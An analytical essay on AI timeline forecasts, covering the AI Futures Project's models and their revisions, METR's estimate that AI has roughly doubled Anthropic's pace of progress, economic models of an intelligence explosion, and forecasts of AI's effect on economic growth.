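In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project conceded that its case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but it now thought the 45% weight it had given such growth was too low. It argued mainly from the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. The AI Futures Project also argued that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones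 do, so an AI that can handle a thousand-year project probably needs to learn little more to handle a two-thousand-year one.

This is a good argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards if AI surpasses people at everything. But it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and a forecast for the next few years depends on both. The horizon could grow exponentially from 15 minutes to several months and only then accelerate.

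titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted neither the past time horizons nor any plausible history of how much AI had sped up research. AI Futures Project traced this largely to a bug. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched the past much better and the exponential one matched it worse, though the group admitted that the good match was luck, because it hadn't checked the fit before publishing. It also agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the same few points.

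Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months. This fix and other corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median under this method from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group paid both critics $500.

They still disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal didn't think people should base life decisions on a model with neither a firm theory nor a record of successful predictions, and advised making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who enrols in law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless soon, whether or not they put a number on it. This seems right as an argument for stating a probability, but it doesn't show that a detailed simulation gives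 a better probability than a rough guess.

### The AI Futures Model

The group released a new forecasting model in December 2025. Its first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. Later milestones are an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work and, finally, superintelligence.

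The main inputs are the leading AI company's computing power and human staff. These produce research that makes software more efficient. More efficient software and growth in training compute both raise effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the coding and, later, more of the choosing and interpreting of experiments, which speeds up the research. Each simulation follows this loop until effective compute reaches the level required for an Automated Coder.

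In the first version, time horizons set that level. A forecaster guesses what horizon an Automated Coder needs and how the horizon grows with effective compute, and the model reads off the effective compute at which the horizon is long enough. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the new model with Lifland's median values gives a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old one. The group breaks down the difference:

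| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year later |
| Other changes to the estimates | 1 year later |

Part of the first row reflects a conceptual mistake in the old model, which implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. Most of the five years therefore came from correcting the model rather than from new facts about AI.

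The superexponential assumption still strongly affected the forecast dates. With the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, switching to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that this one parameter could move the date even more, from 2028 to 2049.

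Kwa built an alternative with 8 parameters in place of 33 and no time horizons at all. The fraction of AI research that AI can do, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve:

*f* = σ(*v* × (ln(effective compute) − ln(*E*)))

Here *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* is how quickly automation rises with capability. Kwa's estimates of *v* imply that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing 5× a year and compute 2.6×, so effective compute was growing 13× a year. If AI could already do half the work then, and growth stayed at 13×, automation would reach 99% between late 2028 and mid-2033. The full model starts from 25–50% automation, lets automation speed up research, and slows the growth in compute after 2029. Its median date is 2032.

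Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His model's agreement with the larger one eases concern about complexity, since 25 parameters turned out to make little difference, but it is weaker evidence that the date is right. Kwa chose his parameter values partly by looking at other forecasting models and asking around, and he couldn't test the model on the past because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

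### Three updates in 2026

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates than before, because METR's new set of tasks showed faster growth and the latest models had kept up the pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes his date about six months earlier. It was a judgement about what the measurements mean and could not have been derived from the measurements themselves.

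By August the forecasters had concluded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way of setting the required level. It was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, instead gave the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. The full model uses the current uplift and its growth rate to determine how automation rises with capability, and from that calculates the effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

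A simpler version uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2×, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20×. Rising from 1 to 19 takes (uplift − 1) 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32×, the full model's median, adds only about four months.

The present uplift is harder to estimate. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04× and 1.2× in an experiment, but thought this was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey in April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4×, which may well be too high. The table shows the date for each figure, starting in August 2026.

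| Present uplift | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2× | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4× | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |

This three-year range is much narrower than the two-decade range Kwa found for the growth of time horizons. But it is based on the assumption that uplift will keep doubling every few months until engineers are no longer needed.

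The forecasters tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. The methods weren't fully independent, because the same person chose the inputs for each. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift estimates.

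| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Just before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These medians include each forecaster's personal adjustments to the model's output. The uncertainty stayed very large. In August, Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

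Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7×, a pace the AI 2027 scenario would not have reached until five months later. In August, Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November.

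All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept the existing model but used only the simulations that showed an acceleration of about 1.7× in November 2026. Those simulations had a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, or somewhat later if they also had to show an acceleration of only 1.2× in May.

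Discarding simulations that don't fit the evidence is a standard way to update a forecast, but it works best when a fair number remain. Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations reached 1.7×. Those simulations had unusual combinations of parameters, and if the real acceleration has a cause that the model leaves out, we can learn little from how they continue. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

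The surprise also depends heavily on METR's estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the speed were 1.3 times that rate and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, AI would have accelerated progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

### What the revisions have contributed

The forecast dates moved later, then earlier again. Corrections to the original model moved its median from August 2027 to November 2029, and its successor first gave a date at the end of 2031. By November 2026, the forecasters expected an even more advanced system in 2027. The new dates are based mostly on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. They don't vindicate the original calculation, which gave an early date because it contained a bug and didn't allow for diminishing returns.

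The model has made the forecasters' reasoning much easier to check, though it hasn't produced a stable date and its most important inputs still depend on judgement. Because the code was public, titotal could find a mistake that shifted the forecast by nine months, and the group could say how much of its five-year shift came from each correction. Nobody can check a bare statement that AGI is ten years away in this way. The model also made predictions about things that people could observe long before general AI arrived, which is how the forecasters learned in November that something was wrong with it and could say how surprised they were.

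The 2027 forecasts will be harder to score because, since August, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. In November it urged companies to pause or slow down. If 2028 begins without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast will have failed unless companies did pause or slow down.

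## Does the intelligence explosion come down to one number?

The forecasts changed in November 2026 because METR found signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Whether such a speedup can sustain itself is an old question. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that if a machine were more intelligent than any person, it could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

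In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the premise this argument needs. His *proportionality thesis* holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. After 50 generations, the machines are over a hundred times as capable as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, there is no explosion. Each machine still designs a better one, but none will ever be more than about 21% more capable than the first.

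In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the premise into a question about returns on investment. He asked how much extra thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission sets off more than one other on average. He treated the size of the return as an open problem.

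### The threshold

Economists already had a model for this, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Applied to AI, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the research effort going on at a given moment. The number β describes how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and λ how much extra effort helps, which is less than proportionally if researchers duplicate each other's work. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

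growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

Growth is steady only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency therefore grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Researchers call this ratio *r*, the returns to research. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it rises if λ is larger than β, which means *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

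The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

Even in this simple model, though, *r* alone doesn't determine how much progress happens. The starting speed also matters, and replacing a few thousand people with a vast number of AI researchers could raise it abruptly. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take about two years at *r* = 0.8. They would take longer at *r* = 1.2 if the first doubling took six months, even though progress would be speeding up in that case and slowing down in the other.

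### Estimating r from two growth rates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared growth in efficiency with growth in effort. Its evidence on efficiency varied widely. The halving time was 16 months for image recognition, the figure Cotra had started from, and four months for Go. For language models, Epoch AI estimated eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14. The cost of running a language model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months.

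Eth and Davidson thought a doubling time of eight months was too long, because it leaves out improvements developers make after the main training run, and 3.6 months was too short, because it includes cheaper hardware and competition. They settled on about six months, or fourfold growth a year. They measured effort by the number of human researchers, which was probably growing more slowly, and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. Outside AI, nearly half of the families of algorithms they considered had hardly improved over several decades, so a new kind of AI could have a very different *r*.

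People aren't the only input to research. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth of all inputs, weighted by how much a company spends on each. They cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grows two- to threefold a year, that salaries make up about a third of development costs, and that the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold. Taking 2.5 for staff and giving compute the other two thirds of the weight, effort grows about threefold a year. Each estimate of algorithmic progress then implies a different *r*:

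| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | *r*, counting staff only | *r*, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (pre-training at the largest scale) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3× (pre-training) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4× (Forethought's figure) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10× (the whole process of making a model) | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Changing only the estimate of efficiency growth can change *r* by a factor of 2.5, from below the threshold to well above it. These figures also use total headcount, because the companies don't publish how many of their employees do research.

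### Experiments need chips

The threshold of 1 assumes that research effort doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. But researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. The simplest way to include this is a *Cobb–Douglas* formula, named after two economists:

effort = labour^*a* × experiment compute^(1−*a*)

If labour doubles and experiment compute stays the same, effort rises by a factor of only 2^*a*. Progress then accelerates only if *a* × *r* is above 1. With *a* = 0.55, *r* has to be above 1.8, and only the last row of the table qualifies. If *a* is instead the share of costs that goes to salaries, one third, *r* has to be above 3, and no row qualifies. Counting compute as an input weakens the case for an explosion because it both lowers the estimate of *r* and raises the level *r* has to reach.

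Cobb–Douglas also fixes how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In that formula, σ is always 1. If σ is above 1, enough planning can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the threshold goes back to *r* > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as efficiency rose, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion on their own.

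Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more computing per employee. A company that needs both in fixed proportions won't. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and fitted two models to them:

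| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour replaces compute easily |
| Experiments close to the size of the best current model | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour can't replace experiments |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same history supports opposite answers because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose, since models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies shifted their spending towards compute throughout. If they were buying FLOPs, which were getting cheaper, the shift suggests that compute is a good substitute for staff, but if they were buying frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive, it suggests that they couldn't do without compute.

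The data don't show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third as large as training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that research used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The raw-compute model has better data, but adding the size of the training runs to the regression changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the model were correct.

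Better algorithms might ease the shortage of experiments because, as Eth and Davidson point out, they have historically reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs. If doubling efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments, the threshold returns to 1 even in the Cobb–Douglas formula. But this works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If they have to experiment on models near the frontier, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow, which cancels the saving.

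### A product of several responses

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into more links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

*r* × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Both responses are ratios of percentage changes, and in the simplest version above they multiplied to exactly 1, because doubling efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers. But better algorithms also produce more capable researchers, which may be worth more than extra copies of the old ones. The product could also be much lower if AI lacks some skill the work requires. With this approach, nobody has to know the correct formula for combining people, AI and chips, because it would be enough to measure how strongly research effort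 responds to capability.

Researchers made a first attempt in September 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helped them implied about 9%. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research 4 times as productive, while a 9% gain would make it 2.4 times as productive. So the loop was still too weak to sustain acceleration, although the researchers thought it had been getting stronger.

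In this model, Good's conclusion doesn't follow even if AI does all the research, because the product can still be below 1. And if the product is above 1 today, it may later fall. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve, so the acceleration would be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *growth spurt*. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, so spurts seem likely.

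Acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might rapidly get better at the well-defined optimisation problems that improve algorithms without getting much better at other work. Progress can also speed up even if the software loop's *r* is below 1, because companies can use the revenue from more capable AI to buy more chips. *r* excludes this effect because it is defined with compute held fixed.

### What METR found at Anthropic

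Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate all this from public data. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free tokens, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

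The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then.

| Estimate | Growth in scores, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
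| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

Taken at face value, 1.9× means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7×, and that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace.

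METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older models may have scored lower than they should have, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On any index of this kind, a doubled slope means doubled progress only if each point represents the same amount of progress.

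METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies to the current pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. It also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw "signs of life". So if the 80% is right, most of AI's contribution came from working with people.

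Readers have to take much of METR's 80% estimate on trust, because they can't check how METR arrived at it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. It also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

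In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Was AI the cause?

The blogger Nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. The acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI doubling its pace, and no one credited coding agents with that because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024, but a very similar one in late 2025.

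This would explain why acceleration looks weaker when METR includes other developers, and it fits METR's view that AI was not the only cause at the start. METR thinks AI is the main reason the fast pace has continued, but the evidence for this is redacted. The two explanations predict different things. If Anthropic caught up on a training method, its progress should continue at the new speed or slow down as the method matures, whereas progress should keep speeding up if AI is doing a growing share of the research.

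Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but argues that it accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, each can use more experiments, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to expand its research compute as well. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, which is 46% of the gain from doubling both.

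METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, not in the compute used for experiments, so the two claims are compatible. They also differ partly in what they attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, one could reasonably credit AI with their effect. But the distinction is essential when asking whether software can take off on a fixed stock of chips, because then there are no extra chips.

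### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, tried to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. *Labour uplift* is easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold uplift to mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for employees who get four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Speeding up employees this way is worth far more than having four times as many, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate each other's work.

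Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled pace of overall progress. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase. If algorithms used to contribute half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast, because compute still contributes only half a unit of the new total of two. If they used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's figure and in AI's share of the credit. The calculation assumes that index scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, whether the gain comes from training compute or from algorithms.

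Next, she assumes that labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas formula, and that experiment compute grew no faster than before. Effort is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. This result depends heavily on these assumptions. The range is 3.5 to 7.4 with Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, and 8 to 27 with an exponent of one third. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew along with labour, an uplift of 2 to 3 is enough.

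Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new speed. She estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be about tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

The growth equation shows how uncertain this step is. The table uses Cotra's other assumptions, a λ of 1, and the assumption from the estimate of *r* above that research effort would have tripled in a normal year.

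| Speed of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed at first | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 7× | 12× |
| 2.5× | 6× | 14× | 32× |
| 3× | 9× | 27× | 81× |

A tenfold uplift fits the top row well, but Cotra's range for the speed of algorithmic progress extends to the bottom row. An 81-fold uplift is hard to believe at a company where AI still can't do the most important work alone, so either algorithms haven't been improving three times as fast for that long, or one of the other assumptions is too pessimistic.

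Cotra notes that her figure is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report, but this is weak support for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's own research had shown that such answers are badly calibrated.

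Records of what employees produce avoid that problem, but they measure the amount of output and not its value. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, then even instantaneous coding would only double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold increase means that the extra code must be replacing some of the other work, unless much of that code is padding. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when a machine writes it. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

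### What the doubling implies about r

If AI caused most of the acceleration, the feedback loop exists and nothing has blocked it so far. That would count against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra labour is useless without extra frontier experiments, unless Anthropic greatly expanded its experiments at the same time. It would also count against forecasts that AI would make little difference this year, such as Greenblatt's, which according to Mowshowitz was a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

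But a doubled speed is compatible with an *r* above or below 1. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to grow 3.5-fold a year and now grows 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about 23-fold a year. If research effort, including the work done by AI, is growing tenfold a year, *r* is about 1.4. If effort is growing thirtyfold, *r* is about 0.9. The benchmark scores and the speedup would be the same in both cases.

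Cotra's tenfold uplift can't be used to estimate *r*, because she derived it by assuming how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is part of what *r* measures. Her warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year also holds only if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic's chips and staff were growing throughout the period, so METR observed a company whose inputs were all increasing, whereas *r* determines what would happen if only the software improved.

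To calculate *r* for Anthropic, an outsider would need to know how fast its algorithmic efficiency and total research effort are growing. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress during its eleven weeks there, but Anthropic redacted them along with other evidence.

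## What do simple economic models say about AI and growth?

Faster AI research doesn't guarantee that the rest of the economy will grow faster. US GDP per person, the value of what the country produces divided by its population, has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, computers and the internet didn't visibly change that rate. In some forecasts, AI adds about 0.1% a year, while in others the economy grows by more than 20% a year. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, Barak uses three short calculations to help explain why the forecasts differ so much.

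### Three calculations

In the first model, AI takes over a whole industry. If the industry makes up a fraction *x* of the economy, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*). Imagine 100 workers, 30 of whom do cognitive work. If AI does that work at no cost and the 30 move to the other jobs, those jobs have 100 workers instead of 70, and the economy can produce 100/70, or 1.43, times as much of everything. Barak estimates that the software industry is 2% of the economy and cognitive labour is 30% or more. Automating all of the software industry would therefore raise GDP by about 2%. Automating all cognitive labour, at a 30% share, would raise it by about 43%, or 3.6% a year if it took a decade.

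This limit applies only if people need the products of different industries in fixed proportions. In a Cobb–Douglas formula, where one input can partly replace another, making 30% of the economy a thousand times as productive would multiply output by about eight.

The second calculation treats AI as extra workers. Barak assumes that GDP is proportional to capital^0.4 × labour^0.6 and that capital, such as machines and buildings, stays the same. The US has about 160 million workers, so ten million AI workers would multiply GDP by (170/160)^0.6, an increase of about 4%. Fifty million would add 18%. Doubling the workforce would add about 50%, or 100% if capital doubled as well.

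In this model, an AI worker can do anything a person can, which is a much stronger assumption than the first calculation needs. Epoch AI thought OpenAI could run seven million digital workers in 2025. If all of them had worked in the US and matched an average employee, they would have added about 2.6% to US GDP. Economists have found no effect of that size. But Barak suggests, as a starting point, that the number of AI workers multiplied by their quality might grow fourfold a year. At that rate, the equivalent of 100,000 workers would become 160 million in a little over five years.

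Barak simplified the third calculation from a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. People still have to do a fraction *ρ* of the work, and AI does the rest *λ* times as fast as they did. A job that used to take an hour now takes *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*λ* hours, so productivity rises by a factor of

1 / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*λ*)

This is a harmonic mean of the two speeds, and it can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

| Share of work left to people (*ρ*) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
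|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 25% | 3.1× | 3.9× | 4× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 2% | 8.5× | 34× | 50× |

Making AI ten times faster barely increases the gain in the top row but quadruples it in the bottom row. The last column is the limit from the first calculation, with *ρ* in place of 1 − *x*.

When AI is already very fast, productivity is roughly 1/*ρ*, so it can grow only as quickly as *ρ* shrinks. If AI takes over 1% of the remaining work each year, productivity grows by about 1% a year. Growth of 20% a year requires AI to take over about a sixth of the remaining work every year. Barak therefore concluded that unprecedented growth depends on whether the share of tasks AI can't do will shrink exponentially.

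Barak showed how the share of tasks left to people might fall exponentially. If the fraction of tasks that take a person longer than *T* hours is proportional to 1/*T*, each doubling of AI's time horizon would halve that share. With a doubling time of six months, AI would go from doing half the tasks in an industry to doing 97% of them in two years. Barak called the assumption about task lengths "very rough and not really justified". The calculation also ignores the time firms take to adopt what AI can do. In the past, automation has advanced slowly and steadily, without an exponential decline in the share of tasks left to people.

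### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu used a different formula. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

gain in productivity ≈ fraction of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

For instance, if AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 12% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.6%. Over ten years, that is 0.06% a year, which is about what Acemoglu found using published estimates of both quantities. His estimate for GDP is somewhat higher because companies also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts it at 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

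The low result comes from the inputs rather than the multiplication. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give 25%, or 2.3% a year, although the theorem is less reliable for changes that large. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham objects to the inputs, pointing out that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI will get no better. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel make the same assumption but arrive at about 1% a year. Cunningham's objection is a serious one for a ten-year forecast, since the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months.

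Cunningham knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that allow for much stronger AI. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples in 15 years. In the other, from Epoch AI's GATE model, AI can do all work by 2034 and world output has grown tenfold by then. The table converts these forecasts, and a Goldman Sachs one that Barak cites, into annual growth. The last column uses Barak's third calculation with infinitely fast AI, which none of the forecasters used to reach their figures.

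| Forecast | Growth per year | Remaining work AI would take over each year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1% (added by AI) | 0.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1% (added by AI) | 1% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5% (added by AI) | 1.5% |
| Korinek and Suh | 7.6% (total) | 7% |
| GATE, counting from 2025 | 29% (total) | 23% |

### Would growth become explosive?

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, debated the high end of this range in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do, and ended by saying anything from 25% to 75% was reasonable. Clancy gave it 10 to 20%.

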